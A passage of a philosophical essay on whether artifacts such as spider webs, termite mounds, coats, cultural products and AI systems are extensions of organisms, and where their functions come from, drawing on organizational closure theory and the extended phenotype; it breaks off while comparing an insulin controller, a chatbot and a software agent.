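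The reply therefore succeeds only in part. It explains where the intentions that can give artifacts their functions come from, so the organism still has a role in the explanation. Some functions also don't depend on intentions, as webs and totem poles show. But when people make something on purpose, its function usually depends more directly on what they intend than on what keeps them alive.

This is enough to establish the part of claim 4 that traces an artifact's function to people, who are alive. It doesn't show that people can give things functions *because* they are alive. That would require a separate argument that only living systems can have intentions, which doesn't follow from the fact that smiths, carpenters and inventors are all alive.

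## Is the artifact inside or outside the organism that maintains it?

Spiders and termites probably don't plan what they build, so a web or a mound can't get its function from an intention, the way a hammer can. On an organism-based view, its function has to come from the living system that builds and uses it. This creates a dilemma for anyone who holds both that artifacts extend their makers and that artifacts have derived functions. If a web is part of the spider, its function is as intrinsic as a kidney's, not derived. If the web is only an instrument, it extends the spider only figuratively.

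A web isn't inside a spider the way a stomach is, but an object's position may matter less than how it is maintained. Supporters of the organizational account propose counting things that maintain one another as parts of an organism, wherever they are.

### Constraints and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, work this proposal out formally. They distinguish processes, which change or consume the things involved in them, from the constraints that steer those processes. An object is a constraint on a process, over the time the process takes, if it meets two conditions:

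- The process goes differently with the object than it would without it.
- The features of the object that make this difference are the same at the end of the process as at the start.

Blood vessels, for example, constrain the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and their shape does not change as they carry it. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds to other molecules but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. Over longer periods, the body grows new vessels and enzymes break down. So something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale.

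Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets the second condition even though it gives energy to the blood. The energy comes from chemicals that the muscle cells use up with each beat. The constraint is the heart's structure, which directs this energy into the blood and is almost exactly the same after the beat as before.

Constraints still wear out eventually, so something has to repair or replace them. Constraint A depends on constraint B if B steers a process that produces or repairs the features A needs to function. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, which assemble proteins in a cell. The dependence is direct if no later step contributes to the same features. An enzyme's final shape depends only indirectly on the RNA that specifies its sequence, because other proteins act on the enzyme afterwards.

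A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set.
2. Each constraint has at least one other in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. The set can't be divided into two sets that are each closed.

Montévil and Mossio hold that a constraint, which steers a process while staying unchanged itself, has a function only as a member of a closed set of constraints that depend on one another. The water cycle isn't such a set. Clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers and rivers into sea, but none of these steers the production of another while staying unchanged. The largest closed set also marks the boundary of the system, so the heart and lungs don't form a system of their own, although each depends on the other.

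### A spider and a termite colony

Most of these examples come from inside the body, but the definitions also apply to a web. A web changes where flying insects end up, and most of it survives each catch, so it constrains the capture of prey. It depends directly on the legs and spinnerets that lay down the thread, and indirectly on the silk glands that supply it. The spider digests the insects and uses the nutrients to maintain its body, including the glands, legs and spinnerets. These parts therefore depend indirectly on the web, which is enough to meet the second condition. So the web belongs to the same closed set as the silk glands.

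The twigs that hold the web up don't belong to the set, because the spider doesn't produce or maintain them. An old web that still traps insects after the spider has moved away doesn't belong either. The spider made it, but nothing in the spider depends on it any more.

Montévil and Mossio want to exclude looser arrangements, such as a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but their dependence on hunting is indirect, because other steps come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body. The spider's dependence on its web is also indirect, since digestion comes between the catch and the upkeep of the glands. However, the group fails the third condition because each hunter and each cook is already a closed system. A web is not closed on its own, because its threads don't produce one another, so the spider and its web can't be divided in the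 same way.

A termite mound constrains the flow of gases. Its tunnels keep their shape during the minutes or hours air takes to move through them. The soil erodes over years, so the mound depends directly on the workers that replace it. The workers depend indirectly on the mound, which lets fresh air reach them and the fungus that digests their food. No single worker makes much difference to the mound. Montévil and Mossio make the same point about the cells in an organ, which usually act as constraints only in large groups. The mound would therefore be part of the colony but not of any one termite.

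### Skin, flows and control

The simplest answer is to draw the boundary at the skin, or at the membrane of a single cell. In *Extended Inheritance as Reconstruction of Extended Organization*, Pontarotti (2016) argues that a physical boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient. Termites, for example, rely on other organisms to break down cellulose, which may live in the termites' bodies or in the nest. A boundary at the skin would put partners that do the same job on different sides.

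Turner counts an artifact as part of the organism if the organism's own flows of matter and energy dominate the physical ones. In a passage that Pontarotti quotes, he calls any sharp distinction between system and environment "thermodynamically indefensible". His criterion suits an inhabited mound, but it is too broad. When people are stuck in a crowded lift, their breathing soon becomes the main influence on the carbon dioxide level in the air, yet nobody would conclude that the lift is part of them. Turner could exclude the lift by requiring that the occupants regulate the air. But regulation alone doesn't distinguish organisms, because a thermostat also achieves homeostasis, as Montévil and Mossio point out.

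Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, accepts closure but looks at what each constraint controls. Two organisms that only supply each other with nutrients are still separate systems. They become functionally integrated when each controls processes within the other. Plants and soil fungi do this in the plants' roots, where both partners help control the surface across which they exchange nutrients. Bich's examples of functional integration also include *Cymothoa exigua*, a parasitic crustacean that makes a fish's tongue fall off by cutting its blood vessels, then attaches itself to the stub and serves as the new tongue.

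Bich classifies webs, birds' nests and beaver dams as constraints in the environment, because animals use them to control the external conditions they live in. A mound would presumably be one too. A burrow that an animal takes over resembles another of his examples, the tiny pores in rock that may have held together the chemicals of early life before cells had membranes. Those chemicals had no influence on how the pores formed, so he treats the pores as scaffolds, not parts.

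The table applies all four criteria to the same cases.

| Criterion | Web in use | Inhabited mound | Burrow taken over from another species | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin or membrane | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Functional control (Bich) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Closure (Montévil and Mossio) | Inside | Inside while the colony maintains it | Inside only if the new occupant maintains and depends on it | Outside, because breathing consumes it |
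| Dominant flows (Turner) | Inside for the flow of insects, outside for air | Largely inside | Inside as far as the occupant controls the air | Outside in open air, partly inside in a nest |

The skin and functional control put the boundary in the same place here, though for different reasons. Bich's contrast between internal processes and external conditions is hard to apply to a spider, because spiders begin digesting their prey outside their bodies, covering an insect with digestive enzymes and sucking up the liquid. Enzymes are a standard example of a constraint, and it would be odd if they stopped being part of the spider's organization when they left its mouth. But if they are still part of it, we need a reason other than position to exclude the web that holds the insect.

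### Extended organization

Pontarotti builds on Turner's work but wants to distinguish more sharply between system and environment. In her account of extended organization, a biological system consists of the constraints that channel its matter and energy, whatever those constraints are made of. The environment supplies the resources the system exploits. For example, some tits learn from other birds how to get particular foods, and she counts the learned behaviour as a constraint and the food as a resource.

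A part can also come from outside the organism. One Hawaiian squid picks up bacteria from the seawater and uses the light they help it produce to hide from predators. Pontarotti counts the bacteria as part of a composite system because of how they interact with the squid. She allows that the parts of such systems depend on one another to different degrees.

A cave that protects animals from predators is a borderline case, since the animals use it without consuming it. Pontarotti assigns it to the environment because its upkeep doesn't depend on the animals, and because the inherited or learned traits that lead them to use caves are enough to explain why each generation shelters in them. But the argument about traits would also assign spider webs to the environment, since inherited spinning behaviour explains why each generation of spiders has webs. Upkeep is a better reason, because a cave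 lasts without its occupants, while a web soon falls apart without its spider.

Upkeep also settles the case of an owl that moves into a burrow dug by a prairie dog. At first, the burrow is like a cave. It becomes more like a web if the owl keeps clearing out soil and redigging where the walls collapse, and needs the burrow to survive or breed. Pontarotti counts contributions to reproduction as well as survival, so a burrow that protects only the owl's chicks could qualify. But then the burrow's function for the owl comes from the animal that maintains it, not the one that made it. Claim 4, which traces an artifact's function to its maker, would have to allow for this.

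Mossio and Pontarotti (2019), in *Conserving Functions across Generations*, make a similar distinction in their account of heredity. They count something as hereditary only if it is a functional part of the system, meaning a constraint within its closed organization. Anything else that stays the same across generations belongs to the environment, even if it helps traits recur. Their definition extends heredity beyond genes but is narrower than ecological inheritance, which can include a cave or a polluted pond.

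A dam is harder to place because it also affects selection. Pontarotti's *Environmental Inheritance* (2022) suggests that the answer depends on the time scale. Over two generations, a dam could be part of what beavers inherit, because they use it to channel matter and energy. Over fifty generations, it could be part of their selective environment, because it might favour some bodily traits over others. Turner's view that the same thing can be part of the environment and the extended organism at once seems better here, because a beaver's teeth could also favour changes in its jaw over fifty generations while remaining part of the beaver.

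### Does closure let in too much?

If closure can include a web, it may include many things that nobody thinks of as parts of an organism. The philosopher Justin Garson argued in 2017 that organizational accounts are too liberal. He imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but that is not its function. Panic disorder is a more realistic example. Each attack makes a person more nervous and further attacks more likely, but we would call the disorder a malfunction.

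Rider replies in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that Garson treats closure as a definition of life or function, to be refuted by counterexamples, when it is better understood as a very general model. Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. On Rider's reading, a theory that aims at generality will fit some odd cases, and should be judged by how well it guides research. One of his examples is a model of how breast tissue forms, which Montévil developed with the cancer researcher Ana Soto. Researchers can add or remove constraints on cells grown in a gel-like culture to find out what each constraint contributes.

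This is a good defence of closure as a research tool, since a model of breast tissue can lead to useful experiments whatever we say about gas leaks. It is a weaker defence of closure as a criterion for what belongs to an organism. Rider points out that a red blood cell can be a stable constraint in a study of what happens inside it, but part of the flow in a study of the circulation. That is harmless, because the two studies concern different processes. But if the boundary of the spider also depended on what a modeller found convenient, the web would be part of the spider in one model and not in another. Its function would then depend on what somebody wanted to explain, which was also a problem with Cummins's definition of function.

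The conditions for closure give a more direct answer to Garson. Closure requires at least two constraints that help to produce or maintain each other, and the laboratory case has only one, the hole in the pipe that steers the gas. A panic disorder involves many constraints in the body, but they belong to the person, and Montévil and Mossio count only the largest closed set, so whether the attacks have a function depends on what they do for the person as a whole. Rider offers similar replies but doesn't rely on them, because he expects any new condition to prompt new counterexamples.

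A chimpanzee strips the leaves from a twig, pushes it into a termite nest and eats the termites that cling to it. The twig owes its shape to the chimpanzee's hands, and the food helps to maintain the hands. If this mutual dependence makes something part of an organism, the twig is temporarily part of the chimpanzee. Requiring that the hands waste away without the twig would exclude it, but the same requirement would exclude eyes, which Mossio and colleagues count as functional, because people's hands survive the loss of their eyes. A chimpanzee's way of living may depend a little on twigs, as a sighted person's depends on eyes, so a strict yes or no about whether the twig is part of the chimpanzee is difficult to defend.

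### How organs differ from instruments

Montévil and Mossio provide a way to think about such cases, although they developed it for organisms that live in close partnership. They propose counting the dependencies between constraints in a small volume inside an organism, then enlarging the volume step by step. Each enlargement adds many dependencies until the volume includes the whole organism, and then the number added drops sharply. It rises again if the volume reaches another organism. They call this measure the "tendency to closure" and suggest that it would be lower for a film of bacteria than for a single bacterium.

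If we apply the measure to a spider, the count climbs quickly inside the body, which is full of enzymes, membranes and vessels that depend on one another. The web adds only a few more. The skin seems such a natural boundary because mutual dependence drops steeply there, even though the closed system extends a little further. The measure is only a sketch. Montévil and Mossio illustrate it with two highly simplified cells and accept that biologists usually can't list all the constraints in a real organism.

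Oxygen is not part of an animal, because breathing consumes it. A cave or a borrowed burrow that its occupant never repairs is an instrument rather than a part, because the occupant does nothing to maintain it. Artifacts that an organism does maintain are more or less organ-like, depending on how much of the organism's own upkeep relies on them and how soon they would fail without maintenance. By this standard, a web that supplies most of a spider's food, an inhabited mound and a dam that beavers keep repairing are all close to organs, although a colony can live without its mound while it rebuilds, and an animal can't live long without kidneys. The chimpanzee's twig is barely organ-like.

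On the organizational account, webs and mounds can therefore be literal extensions of the organism, but their functions are then intrinsic, not the derived functions that claim 4 needs. If constraints have functions only within a closed set, a cave has no function on this account, however useful it is. To treat an artifact as separate from the organism and still give it a real function, we have to appeal to a history of selection or to somebody's intentions. A web belongs to a closed set, and spiders inherited web-building because it caught prey. It could have a function on either basis, so we can say what a web is for without first deciding whether it is part of the spider.

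## Are human tools and buildings extensions of the human organism?

A coat is easier to compare with a termite mound than most human artifacts are, because we can calculate what it does for the body. To stay warm, a person must not lose heat faster than the body produces it. Leaving out evaporation, the rate of loss is

*Q* = *A*(*T*ₛ − *T*ₐ) / *R*

where *A* is the area of the skin, *T*ₛ and *T*ₐ are the temperatures of the skin and the air, and *R* is the insulation between them. Researchers often measure insulation in clo. *Comparative Analysis of the Thermal Insulation of Multi-Layer Thermal Inserts* traces the unit to a 1941 paper by Gagge and colleagues, who had in mind a warm business suit that keeps someone comfortable while sitting in a room at 21°C. One clo is 0.155 square metre kelvin per watt.

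Suppose the skin is at 33°C, which is typical of a comfortable person, and the air is at 10°C. Engineering ToolBox's *Clo* gives the average area of a human body as about 1.8 square metres. Even a naked person has some insulation, because a layer of still air clings to the skin. If that layer is worth 0.7 clo, keeping bare skin at 33°C costs

1.8 × 23 / (0.7 × 0.155) ≈ 382 watts

Clothes worth 2.5 clo, about as warm as light down worn all over, bring the total insulation to 3.2 clo and cut heat loss to about 84 watts. Over a whole day, they reduce heat loss by about 6,150 kilocalories, more than twice what most adults eat in a day.

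The result for bare skin depends on the figure for the air layer, so that figure needs checking. According to Engineering ToolBox's *Clothing, Activity and Human Metabolism*, a naked person sitting in still air is comfortable at 28.8°C and loses 102 watts, 74 as dry heat and the rest through evaporation. With skin at 33°C, a dry loss of 74 watts implies an air layer of about 0.66 clo. A naked person in air at 10°C would then lose about 405 watts.

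The estimate of 84 watts for heat loss is slightly too low, because thick clothes enlarge the surface from which heat escapes. *A Database of Static Thermal Insulation and Evaporative Resistance Values* gives a formula that corrects for this by dividing the insulation of the air layer by the ratio of clothed to bare surface area. For clothes this thick the ratio is roughly 1.75, which raises the loss to about 92 watts. With evaporation added, a person sitting still would slowly cool, but someone standing about would produce enough heat to stay warm.

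The calculation also assumes dry clothes, no wind and steady conditions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO 2003) limits its method for estimating clothing insulation to steady conditions and leaves out rain and snow. A naked person at 10°C would not keep their skin at 33°C, because blood vessels near the surface would narrow and the skin would cool. But letting it fall to 30°C, about where people start to feel uncomfortable, would save only 50 watts.

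*A*/*R* measures how easily heat escapes from the body, as *G* did for gas in a nest, and clothes reduce it from about 17 watts per degree to under 4. By Turner's standard, a coat on its own regulates heat no more than a rock does. But people button their coats, open them and take them off, so person and coat together match heat loss to need. A bear's fur has a similar function, and people count the fur as part of the bear. Judged by how much the body's upkeep relies on it, a coat is close to an organ outdoors on a winter night and barely organ-like in summer.

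A coat's upkeep is less like an organ's, because most people wear coats that strangers made. Someone who sews and mends their own coat is much like a spider with its web, but most wearers buy theirs and so rely on an exchange like the one between the smith and the carpenter.

A house also reduces the body's heat loss, but at a greater distance from the skin. A person wearing 1 clo of clothing indoors at 21°C loses about 82 watts of dry heat, nearly the same as a person wearing 2.5 clo outdoors at 10°C. A coat relies on the wearer's own heat, whereas a house in a cold climate usually needs fuel. Termite mounds also use energy from outside the colony, so needing fuel doesn't make a house less physiological. A bigger difference is that a house serves several people at once.

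### Cooking as digestion outside the body

Spiders begin digesting their prey outside their bodies, and cooking can do something similar for people. Heat makes starch swell and break down into a gel, and Carmody, Dannemann and colleagues (2016) point out in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* that amylase digests starch poorly without this change. They also cite evidence that people today can't get enough energy from raw wild foods, even if they eat meat. If so, people depend on cooking more than on most other uses of tools.

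How much energy cooking adds depends on the food. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* reports a consensus that cooking makes more energy available from plant foods, and cites estimates that it raises the digestibility of their starch by 14 to 23 per cent. In *Starch Origin and Thermal Processing Affect Starch Digestion in a Minipig Model*, however, cooking helped healthy pigs digest potato starch but made no difference to the other starches tested. In pigs whose pancreas supplied too few enzymes, cooking improved digestion of every starch except amaranth, so it may matter most when an animal's own digestion is weak.

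The benefit of cooking meat is doubtful. Heat loosens its structure, but it can also toughen the fibres, and fat drips away over an open fire. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* describes an experiment in which mice ate similar amounts of raw or cooked meat for four days, and their weight changed by similar amounts. A large difference should have shown up in that time, though a small one might not have.

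Carmody and colleagues looked for signs that cooking had changed human genes. They fed 24 mice beef or sweet potato, raw or cooked, for five days and measured which genes were active in their livers. Cooking changed the activity of some genes, and many of these also differ in activity between the livers of humans and other primates. Among the genes in both groups, more showed signs of positive selection in the human lineage than chance would predict. The changes came before the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans, so the researchers conclude that adaptation to cooked food had begun by at least 275,000 years ago.

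This evidence is indirect. Only four mice were fed each diet, and there is no way to know whether cooking is what favoured the human variants. If the conclusion is right, cooking is a case of niche construction, as dairying is, but that would not show that early humans first used fire to cook. *A bioenergetic approach* argues that they kept fires mainly to preserve meat and protect it from other animals. They could have started using hearths for that purpose and cooked on them only later, much as people came to use the phonograph for music only later.

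### From copies of organs to added means

Some philosophers of technology have made the much broader claim that technology in general extends the human organism. *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) compares three versions of this claim and finds problems with each.

Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that people unconsciously project the form of their organs onto the things they make. In his examples, a bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand a bowl, and the nerves telegraph cables. Kapp thought that a tool had to resemble an organ in form to take over its work. Brey objects that fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes have no clear likeness to any organ. One can compare a net to webbed fingers, but only because anything resembles anything else in some way.

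Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist, dropped the requirement that an extension resemble an organ in form. In *Understanding Media*, an extension amplifies or speeds up something that the unaided body or mind already does. Clothing extends the skin's control of heat, the wheel extends the feet, and radio extends hearing over long distances. He expected the last extension to be of consciousness, through computers. His account fits coats and cooking pots well, but Brey points out that electric lights, explosives and electromagnets do things that no human organ does even weakly. Saying that an ionizer and a hand can both "transform matter" is too abstract to explain anything about either.

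David Rothenberg, in *Hand's End* (1993), held that technology mainly extends human intentions. Brey finds it hard to see how an intention could be extended, but he keeps part of the idea. His Extension Thesis is that people start with their bodies and minds as means of getting what they want, and artifacts add to those means. Someone who wants an apple from a tree too tall to climb can get it with a ladder or a long stick. Brey claims that the thesis has no counterexamples. It also covers artifacts that work by convention. A banknote is a means to an end, even though it buys things only because people collectively accept it as money.

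The thesis has no counterexamples partly because it is so easy to satisfy. Brey counts a statue that worshippers use to make contact with the divine as a means to that end, without asking whether they ever make contact. On that reading, an artifact extends people's means whenever they use it for some purpose. Since artifacts are standardly defined as things made for a purpose, the thesis adds little to the definition.

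Brey's thesis also covers much more than artifacts. Brey allows that trained animals and hired workers extend a person's means, such as an expert whom a landlord hires to calculate how much rice to plant. The expert is not part of the landlord. Something can therefore add to what a person can do while being completely separate from them, so Brey's thesis supports only the weak reading, on which artifacts are instruments.

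Some artifacts feel like parts of the body. A blind man using a cane attends to the pavement rather than the cane. Heersmink explains this by the body schema, the brain's working representation of the body's size and position, which can come to include a tool with practice. But this feeling is a poor guide to an artifact's physiological role. As Brey notes, people don't experience the roof over their heads this way, although it may do far more than a cane to keep them alive.

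### Is culture an extended phenotype?

Brey's thesis is not about genes. Dawkins denied that a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype. But in *The gene's-eye view of culture* (2023), a preprint of a handbook chapter, Baumard, André and colleagues argue that many cultural products, including make-up, writing, religious rituals and political constitutions, are human extended phenotypes.

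They concede that these things differ from dams and webs in three ways. People keep inventing new artifacts, and nobody has genes for the content of *Harry Potter*. Human artifacts also improve over generations, whereas beavers don't use old dams as a starting point for better ones. And a cathedral or a law comes from thousands of decisions by people who are mostly unrelated and may have conflicting interests.

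Baumard and colleagues respond to the first difference by arguing that natural selection can favour a flexible way of reaching a goal. The immune system, for example, makes new antibodies against germs that no ancestor met. Male bowerbirds build structures to attract females and decorate them with whatever they find, including plastic chips, coins and rifle shells. A bower decorated with plastic is surely as much an extended phenotype as one decorated with berries, even though no bird evolved to use plastic. Baumard and colleagues hold that human tools are the same kind of thing, since people evolved to seek food, status and partners by any means that works.

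On the second difference, they point out that animals also reuse what earlier generations built. Bumblebees nest in old mouse burrows, and squirrels live off stores that previous owners left behind. People do the same with houses, tools and songs, keeping what suits them and changing the rest. Baumard and colleagues call this an ecological legacy and deny that it is biological inheritance, because nothing in the process evolved to pass on information. Niche construction theorists would disagree about the word "inheritance", but both sides accept that each generation starts with what the last one left.

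For the third difference, they use the idea of a joint phenotype, a trait that several sets of genes influence. Rival bowerbirds steal decorations and wreck each other's bowers. When researchers added extra berries to some males' bowers, rivals did more damage to those bowers. Males offered free decorations used no more than usual. The finished bower therefore reflects both its owner's genes and those of his neighbours.

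These answers refute the idea that an extended phenotype must be rigid or have a single maker, though Dawkins had already allowed for several beavers working on one dam. The answers do less to address his objection to buildings. Baumard and colleagues take the objection to be that no genes code for particular buildings, but Dawkins's test also requires that the structure affect the spread of the genes behind it. A bower meets this requirement because females choose mates by it, whether or not its decorations are plastic. If birds differ genetically in how well they choose decorations, the better variants can spread because they make bowers more attractive to females.

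Baumard and colleagues argue that writing is an extended phenotype of genes for better communication, because those genes spread at the expense of their rivals and writing serves communication. But people could speak long before anyone could write, so the genes didn't originally spread because of writing. Writing would pass Dawkins's test only if heritable differences in how people write gave some gene variant an advantage, and their chapter doesn't identify such a variant for writing or any other artifact. Make-up and warm clothing are better candidates because they could plausibly affect mating or survival, but they would need the same kind of evidence.

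Baumard and colleagues use a broader concept than Dawkins's, which concerns differences between genes. They treat cultural products as expressions of "the human genotype", which people largely share, and note that biologists have no formal definition of "phenotype". In a second version of the chapter, they make the same case without quoting Dawkins's test.

Their argument is closer to Millikan's account of derived functions. If people's capacity for inventing tools has the function of helping them get food, and they use it to make a fishing net, then the net has the function of catching fish. This doesn't require a gene variant that spreads through its effects on nets. The argument therefore supports the claim that artifacts get real functions from living makers, whether or not biologists call a net a phenotype.

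### Artifacts with many makers and users

Nobody builds or maintains a power station alone, and the people who run it are a small fraction of those who use its electricity. The same is true of roads, cities and most modern machines, so it is not obvious which organism such an artifact extends.

McLuhan spoke of extensions of a "social organism" and described dwellings as collective skins. Brey agrees that an artifact that people share for a common purpose extends the group, but many artifacts serve different people in different ways. For example, a seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from paying out. Jeans cover the wearer's legs, and their logo helps the manufacturer sell more jeans.

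Baumard and colleagues apply their idea of joint phenotypes to Notre-Dame in Paris. Senior clergy wanted the most imposing building possible, while the poorer clergy would have preferred something cheaper. Parisians had to weigh the cathedral against food and the defence of the city, and craftsmen had a chance to show off their skill. In this account, the design is a compromise between their interests, and the cathedral has different functions for different people rather than one function for the group.

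These functions can still be real, since whether a seat belt protects the driver or saves the insurer money doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the same artifact can succeed for one party and fail for another, as a cathedral might if it brought the bishop prestige and ruined the taxpayers. We also can't attribute an artifact's function to "the maker", because each party contributed something different and wanted something different in return.

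Another option is to treat the whole society as the system that an artifact helps to maintain. Montévil and Mossio's conditions rule this out, as they did for the hunters and cooks. But in *Affordances and organizational functions*, Saborido and Heras-Escribano (2023) cite work that applies the organizational account to ecosystems and societies, and argue that closure can extend to an organism together with its environment. Their main concept is the affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a particular organism, as a chair offers a person somewhere to sit.

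They see that this threatens the upkeep condition, since an animal doesn't produce most of its environment. They reply that an affordance exists only in relation to an organism. Nothing is edible unless something can eat it, so in that sense the system of organism and environment produces edibility.

This reply would make too many things functional. By the same reasoning, air is breathable only because something can breathe it, so its breathability would be a functional part of the system too. Yet the original organizational account, which Saborido co-authored, doesn't assign oxygen a function. An organism can turn something into food merely by being able to eat it, but making and repairing things takes work. If the upkeep condition no longer requires that work, it can't distinguish a house from a cave.

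### Artifacts that keep nobody alive

Chess sets, cigarettes, contraceptives and weapons seem, to different degrees, to count against the idea that artifacts get their functions by helping to maintain organisms.

Weapons are the least troublesome case. A spear helps a hunter get food, and a sword may keep its owner alive at someone else's expense. Claws and venom also harm other animals, yet they clearly have functions. Weapons seem to be a problem only if an artifact has to benefit people in general. A weapon that mostly endangers its owner is a harder case, but we can still tell what it is for from the owner's intention.

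Contraceptives are harder to classify, because they can be good for the user but bad for the user's genes. Preventing a pregnancy avoids its dangers, and may leave parents with more food and time for the children they have. Suppose a gene variant made people better at using contraceptives, so that they left 5 per cent fewer offspring. In the earlier model, a variant that started at 10 per cent of the population would fall to about 9.5 per cent in one generation. The contraceptive would reduce the variant's spread, whereas an extended phenotype must increase it. On the organizational account, the answer depends on whether reproduction counts as part of what the system maintains, as it must if reproductive organs are to have functions.

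Baumard and colleagues' general answer to such cases is that natural selection favoured the human cognitive system, and not everything people do with it is adaptive. They add that an artifact or practice that harms one party may benefit another. People who pay for rain-making rituals waste their money, but the specialists who perform the rituals earn a living. Cigarettes fit this pattern because they harm smokers and benefit the companies that sell them. But the pattern is better at explaining why companies sell cigarettes than at explaining what makes a cigarette a good or bad one, which has to do with what it does for the smoker.

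A chess set neither feeds nor harms anyone. One reply is that it contributes to its owners' wellbeing, but that is the wrong standard for judging whether a set is defective. Heersmink describes affective artifacts, such as songs, films and photographs, which people use to bring about or manage their emotions. Chess might relieve boredom or keep a friendship going, and people with friends may well live longer. But a set with no bishops is defective even if its owners laugh about it and become closer friends, and a complete set is in good order even if its owner stays up all night playing and becomes ill.

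A more promising reply is that the habit of playing chess and the chess set maintain each other, as a spider and its web do. People who play regularly keep their sets in order and buy new ones, and the sets allow them to go on playing. This also gives the right standard of failure, since a set without bishops doesn't let players continue the habit properly. One could say the same of a whole way of life, with its festivals, uniforms and musical instruments. Mossio and colleagues already tie the function of eyes to a way of living, not to bare survival.

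The drawback is clear with cigarettes. They maintain the habit of smoking very effectively, and smokers keep the factories open by buying more. Cigarettes therefore have the function of sustaining the habit, even as they damage the smoker's lungs. This fits with how people think of cigarettes, as being for something, but the habit they sustain can work against the organism. Their function no longer comes from helping to keep a living thing alive, which was the reason for looking to biology.

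Garson's example of panic attacks also becomes a problem again, because the reply to it was that only the whole person counts as the system. If a habit can be a system too, it is hard to see why a panic disorder can't be one, and its attacks would then have the function of keeping it going. A defender could count only habits that are good for the person, but would then have to define "good". If it means helping the person survive, chess sets lose their function again. If it means what the person values, the explanation depends on people's aims, as intention-based theories say it should.

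It therefore seems better to keep "maintenance" narrow and accept that an artifact's function can come from two sources. Coats, houses and cooking pots help maintain living bodies, and they would do so even for someone who didn't know how they worked. Chess sets are for playing chess because people make and use them for that. Most coats have both kinds of function, since people also intend them to be warm, but many artifacts have only the second kind.

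## Do AI systems fit the pattern of other human artifacts?

Rodrigues's short commentary is still the most direct statement of this view for AI. He counts AI systems as part of the extended human phenotype because, he says, they depend entirely on people at every level, from the design of algorithms to the building of computers and satellites. He accepts that future systems with biological parts might reproduce and regenerate, but considers that fiction for now.

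To pass Dawkins's test, which Rodrigues does not apply, an AI system would have to vary with some human gene variant and help that variant spread. A variant that made people slightly better programmers might well affect the software they write, but, as with an architect's buildings, most people who benefit from the software are no more likely than anyone else to carry the variant. Until someone finds an AI system that meets both conditions, AI systems are extended phenotypes only in the looser sense that Baumard and colleagues apply to make-up and constitutions.

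Without the genetics, Rodrigues has only the argument from dependence. That argument is not enough, because something can depend on people without getting all its functions from them, as maize does. Showing that the functions of AI systems come from people requires looking at purposes.

### Extending agency and extending thought

In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) treats intelligence as the capacity to realise purposes, which a system may set for itself or get from something else. He argues that AI systems always get their purposes from autonomous human beings. An algorithm is a procedure for achieving a given purpose, and neural networks learn from texts and other data that people produced for their own purposes. Noller therefore describes AI as an extension of human agency, more than a tool but not a human-like subject.

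The human origin of the data is weak evidence for this conclusion, because children also learn language and much of what they know from other people, yet they develop purposes of their own. Noller (2025) gives a better reason in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (4E stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended), arguing that language models produce text by recombining statistical patterns and don't pursue ends. He compares them to buildings and public institutions, which shape what people can do without having any purposes. The comparison is harder to accept for systems that developers train to complete long tasks. Whether training can give a system aims that nobody intended is a separate question.

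Noller also denies that AI is an artifact in the way that glasses are. He calls AI a process in which people take part, for example by publishing texts that end up in the training data. But a trained model is a stored set of numbers that a company produces, copies and sells access to, so it is an artifact by Heersmink's definition. Using the model is a process, as playing a violin is, but the thing being used is an artifact in both cases.

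Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose treating AI as part of the user's self. They argue that AI now shapes attention and reasoning so closely that designers should treat the person and the system as one cognitive unit. They draw on the biologist Michael Levin, who defines a cognitive individual's boundary by the region in which it can take measurements and act. Because this boundary can grow, they conclude that sustained use of AI is a "biologically grounded" expansion of the self. They suggest measuring the connection by how much information the person's decisions share with the system's over repeated use. Two business partners who plan everything together would also score highly on this measure, even though they are separate organisms.

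Even if a chatbot is part of someone's thinking, as Clark and Chalmers's argument might allow, that doesn't make it part of their organism. Its place in their thinking depends on its role in activities such as remembering and reasoning, but whether it is part of the organism depends on what it does for the body's upkeep and what the body does for it. A mathematician could work out a proof with a chatbot that does nothing for her metabolism, while an automatic insulin pump can help keep its wearer alive when he is asleep and not thinking about anything.

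### An insulin controller, a chatbot and a company's agent

The table compares three kinds of system on four questions. The software agent in the last column is a program that carries out an instruction by taking a series of actions, such as searching records and issuing payments.

| Question | Insulin controller | General chatbot | Company's software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it regulate? | The wearer's blood glucose | Nothing in the user's body | At most a business process |
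| Who maintains it? | The wearer and the manufacturer | The developer | The company and the developer of the underlying model |
| Who depends on it? | The wearer | Some users, and the developer for income | The company, its staff and its customers |
| Whose needs set the standard of failure? | The wearer's | The user's or the developer's | Mainly the company's |

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Later readings reflect earlier doses, so the device and the body form a feedback loop that does some of the work of a healthy pancreas.

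Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 168 people to either such a system or a pump and sensor without this kind of automatic control. Those with the automated system kept their glucose in the target range (70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre) 71 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent before the trial. The other group stayed at 59 per cent. The difference was about two and a half hours a day.

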